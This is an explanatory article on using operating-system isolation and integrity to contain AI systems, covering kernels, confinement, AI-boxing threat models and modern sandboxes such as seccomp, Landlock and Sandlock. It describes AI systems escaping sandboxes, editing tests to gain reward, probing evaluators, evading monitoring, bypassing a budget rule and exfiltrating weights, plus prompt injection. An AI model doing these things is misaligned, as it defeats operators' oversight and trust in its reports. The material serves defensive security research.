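# Operating-system isolation and integrity as containment for advanced AI systems

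## What does it mean to contain an AI system with an operating system?

An AI system is software, and the operating system of the computer it runs on decides which files it can read, which devices it can use and which other machines it can reach. Containing an AI system means using that control to keep its effects within limits its operators set, whatever the system tries to do. The machine and its operating system are called the host, and the restricted software is called the guest. Computer scientists worked out most of the relevant ideas in the early 1970s, because people with different access rights had begun to share one computer, which had to keep one person's program away from another person's data.

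An AI system can be contained whatever its goals, whereas alignment is the attempt to give it goals its operators would endorse. Containment depends on whether the host can keep the system confined, which depends on some fairly simple mechanisms.

### How a computer keeps programs apart

A program on a disk is a list of instructions. It becomes a process when the operating system loads it into memory and starts it. An ordinary server runs hundreds of processes at once. The kernel is the core of the operating system. Harvard's *Kernel*, a set of course notes, defines it as the software that runs with full machine privilege. Processes do not have that privilege.

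The kernel and processes are both made of instructions, so the processor needs a way to tell them apart. It keeps a number, the current privilege level, in one of its registers (small stores inside the chip). On x86-64 processors the number is 0 while the kernel runs and 3 while a process runs. Certain instructions work only at level 0, including those that reprogram the machine's timer or switch its map of memory. If a process tries one, the processor raises a fault and starts the kernel, which generally kills the process. The timer interrupts whatever is running every millisecond or so, so the kernel can run. Without it, a process in an endless loop would keep the processor forever.

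The kernel protects memory by writing page tables, which map the virtual addresses a process uses to locations in the physical memory chips. On every access, the processor looks up the address in the process's table and either finds the physical location or raises a fault. The table covers memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and each entry has flags for whether the page exists, whether unprivileged code may access it, and whether it can be written to. Two processes with different tables can use the same address to reach different memory, and neither has an address for any location that its own table leaves out.

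So a process can calculate by itself, but for nearly everything else it must ask the kernel, and the request is a system call. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that acts by issuing commands, issues a command to print a file. The host starts a process for the command. Roughly the following then happens, on the account that Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter, give of system calls in general:

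1. The process calls a library function to open the file. The library puts the arguments and the number of the desired system call in agreed places and executes a special trap instruction.
2. The trap raises the privilege level and, in the same step, jumps into the kernel. The process has no say in where it lands. The kernel fixed the entry points when the machine booted, so a process cannot jump to the line just after a permission check.
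3. The kernel looks up the call number and compares the identity attached to the process with the permissions on the file. It returns either an error or a small number that stands for the open file.
4. The process makes a second call, to read, and supplies that number and the address where it wants the data. The kernel has to check this address too. If it did not, a process could give an address inside the kernel and have the kernel overwrite its own memory.
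5. The kernel fetches the data from the disk, letting other processes run while it waits, and copies it to the address.
6. A return instruction lowers the privilege level again, and the process carries on from where it stopped.

The kernel compares an identity with a rule, regardless of who wrote the command or why. Much of the appeal for AI safety is that this check doesn't require a theory of the model's goals. The check is also limited for the same reason, because the kernel will carry out a harmful action if the rule permits it.

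### Isolation and integrity

Isolation means preventing a program from reading, changing or reaching anything it has not been given access to. Integrity means that nobody has altered code, data, logs or hardware settings without authorization. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) distinguish unauthorized modification of information from unauthorized release, and note that a saboteur can change data without seeing it.

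Isolation and integrity each depend on the other. Suppose a host correctly gives every process its own page table, but one process has found a way to modify the kernel's instructions. That process can rewrite the code that fills in page tables and grant itself all of memory, so the loss of integrity ends the isolation. Now suppose every file on a host has the right permissions and nobody has tampered with anything, but any process may send commands straight to the disk. As the Arpaci-Dusseaus observe, such a process could read or write the entire disk, and all protection would be gone. The permission records are on that disk as well, so any process could alter them and destroy the host's integrity.

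Page tables keep processes out of the kernel, and the page tables stay correct because processes cannot get into the kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder describe using protection mechanisms to protect their own implementation as a common strategy and an occasional cause of confusion. This circular protection has to be set up at boot, when whatever code the machine finds runs with full privilege.

### How much must the operator trust?

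In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. Existing defences were designed to keep intruders out. In the expert panel report *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) argued that the hard case was the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access and attacks from inside by programming. An AI agent with a command line also has legitimate access and could attack in the same way.

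The panel's answer was the concept of a reference monitor, in which the system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what is authorized. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject (a user or process), a column for each object (a file or device) and the permitted actions in the cells. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* treats system calls as typical of the requests such a mechanism authorizes. Anderson set three conditions that any real implementation must meet.

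- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the checks, the checks are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run unchecked, they become part of "the security apparatus" and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

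The second condition is an early version of what engineers now call the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. People belong in the definition because they can undermine the system they maintain. Anderson worried that someone maintaining the operating system could plant a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls. He asked for staff with security clearances and for compilers that were either certified free of trap doors or produced output that could be independently checked.

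The report applied the conditions to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. Like a reference monitor, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But this check was not always invoked, because a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. On tampering, a number of penetration exercises against the system had already succeeded. Anderson extended the criticism to every commercial system then available.

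Anderson doubted that hiring good attackers to try to break into a system could show whether it was secure. Such teams had always succeeded so far, but even if one failed, the system's security would remain unknown. The objection applies equally to testing a sandbox by letting an AI model try to escape from it.

Size also matters because a larger system tends to have a larger attack surface, the set of interfaces through which a guest can try to affect its host. Anderson (1972) noted in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that so much code in systems of the time ran with full privilege that a malicious user had many places to attack, chiefly the input and output interface and the service functions the system supplied. Early Unix had around twenty system calls, by the Arpaci-Dusseaus' count, and most operating systems now have a few hundred, each of which accepts arguments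 from untrusted code.

The standard response is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder say that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to read when something goes wrong. Their second rule is to start with no access and list what is permitted, rather than start with full access and list what is forbidden. This makes omissions easier to notice, because somebody complains when a legitimate program lacks a permission it needs, while a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

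### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the guest can access only what the operator has given it, it may still leak that information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. The service might do its job badly, which the customer could at least see from the wrong answers, or it might pass the data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data. Lampson accepted that some useful programs may stop working under this constraint.

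His list of leaks begins with obvious ones, such as the service writing to a file its owner can read or sending its owner a message. The service may also encode information in the bill. It may signal by opening and closing a file that another program can test, or by making the whole machine run slower and faster. He sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

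A program would certainly be confined if it called no other program, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical because it rules out system calls. His weaker rule lets the confined program call programs the customer trusts and requires the customer to confine any other program that it calls. Confinement then depends on the supervisor, as people then called the kernel, which has to find and block every path through which information could leak. Lampson conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way of identifying all these paths in a system of even moderate complexity. The customer must either dictate what goes into the remaining channels or accept some leakage and bound its rate.

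With an AI system, the operator is the customer and the model is the service. The legitimate channel is now the model's answer, which the operator wants, rather than a bill of a few bits.

### The model host and the tool sandbox

Today's AI agents usually depend on two different computers. The first is the model host, a server or group of servers that holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It has accelerators, which are specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Hosts like this are used for both training and inference, which means running a finished model. During inference the model takes in text and produces text, including requests to run commands. A controlling program picks out each request, sends it to the second computer's tool sandbox, a restricted environment where an ordinary process runs the command, and returns the output to the model as more text. The sandbox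 holds the files the model is working on, but it does not need to hold the weights and can be in a different building from the model host.

If a command escapes the sandbox, the escaped process, perhaps a short script, gains access to whatever the sandbox's host can reach, such as other sandboxes on the machine, stored passwords, or a network connection. That may be enough to do serious harm, but the model's weights are still on the model host. To copy them out, a person or program must find that host on the network, present credentials it accepts, gain permission to read the weights, and send them past any limit on outgoing data. The last step can be slow. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. In the meantime, the model receives the escaped process's findings only as text sent back to the model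 host, so an operator who shuts down inference stops the planning, but not any script already running elsewhere.

This separation depends on how operators configure their systems, and they can configure them badly. If someone runs a small model on a laptop and lets it issue commands there, the laptop is both the model host and the sandbox host, so a single escape may reach everything. Using a separate sandbox host is not much safer if it stores a key to the weight storage. A thief or a disloyal employee can also take weights directly from the model host, without going through a sandbox.

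### How AI researchers took over the idea

Early writers on "boxing" an AI pictured a single box and worried mostly about the people guarding it. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was intrinsically impractical. He suggested that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally set you free. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky later tested something like this by playing the AI in conversations with human gatekeepers, whom he persuaded to release him even though they had money at stake. Others repeated the result. A role-play between humans is weak evidence about machines, but it does show that a kernel is no help when the AI gets out by persuading people through a channel it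 is allowed to use, which Lampson called a legitimate channel.

In his 2012 paper *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy explicitly borrowed from computer security when he wrote of an "artificial intelligence confinement problem". Babcock and colleagues describe one of his proposals, which is to let the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. This amounts to Lampson's bound on a channel's capacity. The answers to ten four-option questions carry 20 bits in total, which leaves little room for persuasion but also limits the AI's usefulness.

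Babcock and colleagues moved the discussion towards engineering. They treated an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a special case of untrusted code, subject to least privilege like any other, and drew up requirements for a container around the software on which the AGI is built, which is the model host. In their leading example, an AGI learns to play Super Mario Brothers, finds bugs in the game that let it run its own code, and breaks through a second layer onto the server. They describe the AGI as then loose on that server. Under the divided arrangement described above, the same two steps would put a process on the sandbox's host and leave the weights untouched.

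They also graded containment by how much it burdens developers, from light (about as much trouble as adopting a software library) to heavy (severely hindering the AI's development or usefulness). They thought that research in 2016 did not need anything beyond light measures, and that developers were unlikely to adopt more. They expected light measures to be inadequate for systems that had demonstrated an ability to improve themselves.

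## What could an AI system do to its host, and what could the host do to it?

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues drew up a threat model for AI containment, an account of who might attack, by what route and for what purpose. The attacker is the system that researchers are testing. They imagined an experimental AGI with some goal and asked what would help it reach that goal. They did this without assuming that the AGI would be malicious.

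Staying in operation would usually help an AGI achieve its goal, and so would passing a test, even if the AGI lacks the property that the test measures. An AGI that controlled the test environment could pass more easily, and one with copies on other computers could keep running after somebody ended the test. Security flaws in the host would make all of this easier, so an AGI with almost any goal would have a reason to look for them. Babcock and colleagues made this claim for a wide range of motivational systems and said that it would not hold for all.

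### The Super Mario example

In full, their example of the AGI that plays Super Mario Brothers runs as follows.

1. Researchers train the AGI to get the highest score it can, and reward nothing else.
2. It tries running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows, including what a programmer would call bugs. To the AGI a bug is one more way in which the game responds to the controls.
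3. Some bugs let a player run arbitrary code, as human players have already found. The AGI uses one to write the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field, which is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.
4. The software between the game and the AGI may copy the score into a wider number before passing it on. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for AI research, does this. If the wider number has 64 bits, the maximum is about four billion times higher, but the AGI can only reach it by running code on the host, outside the game. It looks for a second flaw and finds one.
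5. It now has code running on a server. Depending on the server's configuration, it may discover the internet, and on it other games of Mario with low scores.

Every step raises the score, so the AGI needs no other motive. This argument holds only if training produces a system that pursues the reported score rather than good play, and if the software that computes the score runs where the AGI's code can reach it. Operators can remove the second condition by computing the score on a separate machine. The AGI then gains nothing by breaking out of the game unless it can also break into that machine.

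Babcock and colleagues concluded that it may be unsafe to run the tests that would show whether an AGI is safe to test. To learn whether an AGI would exploit security flaws, researchers have to run it somewhere, and if that environment has flaws they don't know about, the AGI may escape through them during the test. Researchers therefore need a container that would hold a system much more capable than the one they think they have.

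Developers could raise capability in small steps, so that each system behaves much like the one before. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, accepted that gradual progress would let researchers learn from experiments, although an AGI might form new kinds of plans once it surpassed its makers. If capability rises sharply after some critical point, small steps may not be possible. How well this approach works therefore depends on how much can change between one test and the next.

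### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container, by which they meant the whole protective environment around an AGI. In the usual, narrower technical sense, a container is a group of processes that share a machine's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine.

- The container should block unintended channels. The obvious one is the internet, but an AGI might also signal through radio interference, read deleted files in a disk's free space, or store information for a later test. Blocking these prevents leaks to the outside and keeps one test from spoiling the next.
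- It should protect log files and debugging information. Otherwise a programmer who inspects the AGI may see what the AGI wants to show, and a dangerous system can pass as a safe one.
- It should support reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that the AGI is operating correctly. One might halt the AGI and alert its developers if it entered a part of the computer that they had put off limits. The AGI should be unable to remove the tripwires or study them in detail. They prevent it from quietly building a small breach into a full escape.
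- It should make runs reproducible. Given the same inputs and the same random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), the AGI should do the same thing again. Without this, researchers who see alarming behaviour once may never be able to bring it back and study it.
- It should allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a pristine state after a test. In particular, the AGI should never be able to rewrite firmware, the software stored inside devices such as disks. A secure reset prevents the AGI from surviving its own deletion.
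- It should isolate tests from one another, so that experiments on the same hardware cannot exchange information. This prevents two systems from pooling what they know, or one from contaminating the other's results.

In slides on the same problem, Babcock and colleagues add a seventh requirement, that only the intended code runs, and only in the intended places. The slides also show that the worry about resets is practical, since people have written malware that survives a restart inside a graphics processor, and malware that hides in the firmware of USB devices or disk controllers and reinfects the computer from there.

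Most of these requirements concern integrity, which an air gap (the absence of any physical connection to outside networks) does little to protect. An AGI on a disconnected machine could still falsify its results or alter the hardware. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no available software that met all six requirements, but they thought engineers could build such software mostly from existing parts.

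### What the 2017 guidelines changed

The guidelines divide containment into seven subproblems, including human factors, the management of sensitive information and graceful degradation (the failure of one part should not bring down the rest). They describe containment as a way for researchers to test an AGI while they try to give it good values and a willingness to accept correction, and an AGI with both would not need containment.

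Babcock and colleagues distinguished two kinds of tripwire in the guidelines. Semantic tripwires respond to the content of the AGI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers, and nobody can design them in detail without knowing how the AGI works. Technical tripwires respond only to how the program executes, such as signs that it has modified itself. An operating system can provide technical tripwires even if its designers don't know the AGI's algorithms.

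The guidelines also gave more attention to hardware. An AGI would probably run on a cluster of connected machines, and existing sandboxes were not designed for that. It would also need graphics processors (GPUs), whose drivers have low-level access to hardware and a complicated attack surface. In their slides, Babcock and colleagues quote a former Nvidia developer who estimated that such a driver has one to two million lines of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. Anderson had thought a much smaller body of code far too large to verify. Babcock and colleagues also searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

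Their advice on sensitive information is outdated. They suggested keeping psychology books and manuals for the container's software away from the AGI, and thought this feasible because researchers control everything that a contained AGI learns from. Language model developers now often take their training data from the public internet, where those manuals are available. A sandbox today therefore has to contain a guest that may know the sandbox's documentation well.

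### Threats to the host, from training to deployment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for agents at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model issues commands in a sandbox. The training framework then computes a reward from signals such as the share of software tests that pass, and uses it to update the weights.

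Some of those signals come from the sandbox, where the agent can influence them. Suppose the task is to repair a program and the agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes. If the framework accepts the result, the update makes such edits more likely. The agent has then changed its own weights without any access to the machine that stores them.

Developers call this reward hacking, and it is common enough that training software looks for it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which presents a training framework, reports several examples that AI agents found by searching the logs. According to *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to add excessive disclaimers because these satisfied a reward for honesty. Stronger isolation would not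 have prevented this, because the agents wrote ordinary text through a channel they were allowed to use.

Huang and colleagues warn that agents in training may also do ordinary damage, such as corrupting file systems, exhausting a machine's resources or interfering with system components, which can disrupt other work on the same machine. One DeepSeek machine can hold up to 3,200 containers, or 800 microVMs (stripped-down virtual machines), so a single escape could affect many other runs. DeepSeek puts the trusted GPU servers and the sandboxes on separate networks with one permitted path between them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar division, in which one system trains the model and another runs the sandboxes.

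A false score during evaluation usually doesn't change the model's weights, but it misleads the people who decide whether to release the model. *CheatBench* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that agents probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution. In other cases, agents retrieved the reference solutions to public benchmarks or tried to evade monitoring, and in incidents in 2026, agents breached their sandboxes and attacked outside systems. These cases match much of the Mario example, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the 2016 threat model, because a system that only pursues a score has enough reason to do all of these things without any interest in its own survival.

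The obvious way to protect logs is to write them where the agent cannot reach them. *Airlock* (2026) proposes a second virtual machine for each agent, which handles and records all of the agent's network and storage traffic. The policies on that traffic stay in force even if the agent takes complete control of its own virtual machine. In tests, file-system performance and response time for small network messages worsened by under 15 per cent, while network bandwidth fell by half or more.

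Internal use is harder to contain because the model needs real access to do its work. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment where research agents build AI systems, with their own training runs and budget. In one run, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found that it could break a rule on which model to use as a teacher by calling other models, without the cost counting against its budget. A separate monitoring agent reported the probing, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. This was a failure of least privilege rather than of the kernel, because the environment gave the agent more access than the researchers meant it to use.

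*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat, which may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. The draft has no measures specific to such models, partly because defences against hostile states overlap with those needed against a misaligned model. The overlap is good for preventing copying, since the weights are the same size whoever sends them. It is probably worse for preventing sabotage, because a model that writes research code has permission to change that code.

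Some items in the 2016 threat model are now features of deployed products. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which people run on their own machines with access to their files, email and accounts. These agents can modify their own code, keep memory between sessions and run on a schedule. These features belong to the program around the model. The model's weights typically stay on a provider's servers, so wiping the user's machine removes any changes the agent has made to it.

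To copy itself fully, an AI would have to take its weights out of the model host and find another machine able to run them. This is still conjecture, and Thiergart and colleagues describe it as something models may attempt. The breaches of 2026 show that agents can get out of a sandbox, which is only the first step.

### Threats to the weights

Whoever controls the kernel of a model's host can copy the model or change it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) examined copying. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

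- Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs and untargeted attacks.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professionals, at moderate effort.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. It calls for two independent layers of security, and for software interfaces that let staff use the weights but make them hard to copy.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. It calls for four layers and for hardware that limits how fast data can leave.
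- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It calls for eight layers and, except in production use, for weights on a completely isolated network.

RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. It also stressed that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a perfect kernel would not protect against a bribed administrator or a forgotten second copy of the weights.

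The experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output limits. Suppose the only link out of the machines holding a one-terabyte model carries one megabit per second. Copying the model over that link would take about 93 days. The same link could carry roughly 20,000 English words a second, which might be enough for internal research but far too little for a public service with millions of users. The experts who called such limits very useful and those who expected severe harm to legitimate use may therefore have had different services in mind.

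*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the original levels weight security levels and adds five more for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better. Output limits do little to protect these insights, because a researcher can reveal one in conversation. Thiergart and colleagues turned the top weight security level into draft requirements for 2028 or 2029. Under these requirements, weights would be kept in enclaves that run only approved, signed code and have a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, while AI researchers' experiments would run outside the enclaves. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

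Companies do not publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

RAND's levels measure only how well a company keeps its weights secret. RAND deliberately left out model integrity, training-data poisoning, and hostile instructions that do not lead to code execution. A company could therefore reach a high level and still run a model that somebody had tampered with.

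Thiergart and colleagues do cover integrity. An attacker could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, by altering the weights directly or by placing material in the training data. An operator can detect direct alteration by comparing the weights with a signed record, and attestation (a signed report by the hardware of which software a machine has loaded) can extend the check to the host. Neither helps if the training data were compromised before the weights were signed. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold outside data in a separate staging area for automatic screening and human review, but they concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

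### Threats from software, neighbours and files

An AI system also depends on software that its operators did not write. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", the extensions that third parties write for OpenClaw. OpenClaw itself had accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical, since its release in November 2025. The same kind of attack can enter a company's training systems through an ordinary software library.

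Physical memory is a less obvious weak point. Repeatedly accessing certain rows of a memory chip can change bits in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had corrupted memory this way from within a JavaScript interpreter by 2015, and worried that an AGI might do the same to its host. Another tenant of the same machine could in principle corrupt the AI's weights, which are also stored in memory. Other tenants can also spy. The 2016 slides cite an attack that used the timing of a processor's cache, its small fast memory, against encryption in a virtualised environment.

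Hostile content is the most awkward case for an operating system. In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions, and the model follows them. The kernel's permission checks pass because an authorised process is reading a file it is allowed to read. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the program that runs it to a kernel. All four agents they tested lacked the equivalent of process isolation, because each put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. All four also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, much like a kernel running its checks inside the process being checked. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some things agents do will remain insecure by design.

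Prompt injection connects the two halves of the threat model. A file on the host can cause a model with good goals to act against its operator, misusing any permission it has. Operators therefore have reason to treat an agent as untrusted code even if they are confident of its alignment.

The table below labels a threat "observed" if someone has reported it in actual use or testing, "demonstrated" if researchers have produced it on purpose, and "conjecture" if the case for it rests on what an attacker could do.

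| Threat | Property it breaks | Kind of mechanism that answers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches other machines | Isolation | Virtual machines; network rules enforced outside the guest | Observed |
| An agent evades monitoring or alters logs | Integrity | Logs kept outside the guest, as in *Airlock* | Attempts to evade monitoring observed |
| An agent obtains a false score | Integrity | Scoring on a separate machine; review of logs | Observed |
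| An AI system survives a reset | Integrity | Firmware the guest cannot write; fresh disk images | Observed in human-made malware; conjecture for AI |
| An agent changes its own program | Integrity | Read-only files; signed code | A normal feature of some agents |
| A model changes its own weights | Integrity | Separate model host; checks on rewards | Observed indirectly, through rewards; direct editing is conjecture |
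| A model copies its weights elsewhere | Isolation | Separate model host; limits on outgoing data | Conjecture |
| People steal the weights | Isolation | Few authorised users; copy-resistant interfaces; limits on outgoing data | Leaks observed |
| An attacker alters weights or training data | Integrity | Signatures and attestation; screening of data | Conjecture for frontier models |
| A software dependency contains malicious code | Integrity | Lists of approved software; signed packages | Observed |
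| A program causes memory faults | Integrity | Separate hardware; error-correcting memory | Demonstrated on ordinary computers |
| Another tenant spies on the AI system | Isolation | Dedicated machines; encrypted memory | Demonstrated against other software |
| A file gives the agent hostile instructions | Integrity | Separation of trusted and untrusted text; least privilege | Demonstrated |

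## How do containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines isolate an AI agent?

When an ordinary process makes a system call, the host's kernel handles it. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that kernel an agent's command can still reach. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, by Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, describes the options as a spectrum along which functions move out of the host's kernel and into an isolated guest environment.

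Developers of AI agents use different levels of isolation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that SWE-agent and OpenHands run commands in Docker containers, while mini-swe-agent runs them in plain processes. Cline keeps a separate version history of the project, which helps undo damage but does not prevent it. Commercial hosting is more uniform. According to *Tide* (2026), the platforms that run agents in the cloud give each agent its own microVM.

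### Containers

Linux builds containers from namespaces, which limit the resources a process can refer to, and control groups, which limit how much memory, processor time and other resources it can use. A process with its own mount namespace sees only the file tree that the operator assembled for it, and a process with its own network namespace may see no network interface. Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research*, published by a security company, explains that Linux implements both features by attaching extra fields to each process. From the host, a container's process looks like any other.

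A container can keep an agent from reading its user's SSH key, a file that grants access to other machines, if the operator leaves the home directory out of the container's file tree. But the agent's system calls, including the one to open that file, still run in the host's kernel. A process that can exploit a flaw in the kernel may take control of it and of every container on the machine. For this reason, Unit 42 does not consider ordinary containers true sandboxes. It lists five vulnerabilities, catalogued between 2014 and 2019, that could each lead to a breakout, and expects most kernel exploits to work from inside a container.

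### Narrowing the shared kernel

An operator can keep the shared kernel but limit how much of it the guest can use. The usual tool on Linux is seccomp, which attaches a small filter program to a process. The kernel runs the filter at every system call, and the result determines whether the call goes ahead, fails or kills the process. The process cannot remove the filter, and any process it starts inherits the same filter. *SysComb* (2026) argues that filtering closes off kernel code that may contain flaws, especially new code, and limits what a compromised program can do.

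A seccomp filter can forbid a program from opening files altogether, but it cannot allow one file and forbid another. The filter receives only the system call's number and raw arguments. For a call that opens a file, the argument that identifies the file is the memory address where its name is stored, and the filter cannot read the name at that address. A fixed filter also has to permit every call the program will need at any point in its run. *SysComb* proposes switching filters automatically as a program moves from one phase to the next. Earlier systems that did this required changes to the program, a modified kernel or an additional trusted process.

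Running several containers on one machine makes the problem worse, because the host has to expose every system call that any of them needs. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes SySched, a scheduler that places containers according to the system calls they use. SySched reduced the host's attack surface by 20 per cent.

Landlock covers much of what seccomp misses. A process can, without administrator rights, give the kernel a list of directories it may read or write, and the kernel then enforces that list on the process and its descendants. The kernel applies the rules to the file it has actually found, so Landlock avoids the seccomp filter's problem with file names. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports (the numbered endpoints of network connections) and some communication between processes.

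Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes rules that users cannot relax. With ordinary permissions, a file's owner can change who may read it, and so can an agent running under the owner's account. The two common Linux systems for mandatory control are SELinux and AppArmor. SELinux labels processes and files and checks each pair of labels against a policy, while AppArmor gives a program a profile of the paths it may use. Both can restrict even a process with administrator rights. Their policies are laborious to write, because one that is slightly too strict breaks programs in ways that are hard to trace.

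Capsicum, first built for the FreeBSD operating system, lets a process enter a mode in which it can no longer open anything by a global name. The process can use only the handles it already has on open files and connections, each with its own list of permitted operations. Such a handle is an access capability, an unforgeable token that grants specific rights. A test program that holds a handle on the source directory can open files beneath it but cannot open the SSH key, because it has no handle that leads there. This is close to pure least privilege, but most existing software opens files by name and has to be adapted.

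### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp into a sandbox for agents on a developer's own machine. It has to start quickly because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each would be noticeable. It also has to run without administrator rights, which developers often can't use freely. Wang and Zheng call Capsicum its closest ancestor.

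Its main design rule is to settle each question as early as possible. If the answer is known before the command starts, such as which directories it may write to, Sandlock turns it into a Landlock or seccomp rule and the kernel enforces it alone. If the answer depends on something that happens during the run, the request goes to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. If neither can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request. A command that wants to connect to a server under a host-specific rule goes through these steps:

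1. The command makes the system call to connect, and supplies the memory address where it has stored the destination.
2. The seccomp filter recognises the call. The kernel suspends the command and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the destination out of the command's memory and compares it with the permitted list. It looked up the network addresses of all permitted hosts when the sandbox started, so a later change in the name system has no effect.
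4. If the destination is on the list, the supervisor duplicates the command's network socket and makes the connection itself, from its own copy of the destination.
5. The command resumes with a working connection.

The copy in the third step matters because another thread of the same program could change the destination after the supervisor reads it. If the supervisor only approved the call and let the kernel carry it out, the kernel would read the destination again and use the changed value.

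A rule about hosts may still be too coarse, since one network address can serve several sites. Sandlock can send web traffic through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path of each request. This works for encrypted traffic only if the command accepts a certificate that the sandbox issued.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a six-core workstation. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, which took about 44 times as long under Docker. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise, while Docker reached about 76 per cent of the unconfined speed. Supervising network traffic increased the time for a small message and its reply from 20 microseconds to 55, which hardly matters to an agent that waits a tenth of a second or more for each answer from its model.

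Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the rules, such as an attempt to read a forbidden directory, and all ten gave the result the policy required. These were fixed cases with known right answers, so they give little indication of how well Sandlock would resist a determined attacker. Its memory limit, for instance, counts only what a program requests through certain system calls, and they say that control groups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. They exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

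Nvidia's OpenShell uses a similar division. As *Airlock* describes it, a small broker process traps every network call the agent makes and forwards it to a supervisor in a separate container, while Landlock limits which files the agent can access. In both designs, the supervisor makes finer decisions than the kernel could. But if the supervisor shares a kernel with the agent, one kernel flaw can defeat both the supervisor and the kernel's own controls.

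### WebAssembly

A language runtime can prevent a program from making any system calls itself. WebAssembly, an instruction format that a runtime translates for the processor, has no instruction for making a system call. A WebAssembly program stores its data in one continuous block, called linear memory. Its loads and stores refer to positions within that block, and the runtime ensures that a position beyond the end causes a fault. The program can affect anything outside only by calling functions the runtime supplies. A standard set of these functions, the WebAssembly System Interface, lets an operator grant access to one directory and nothing else.

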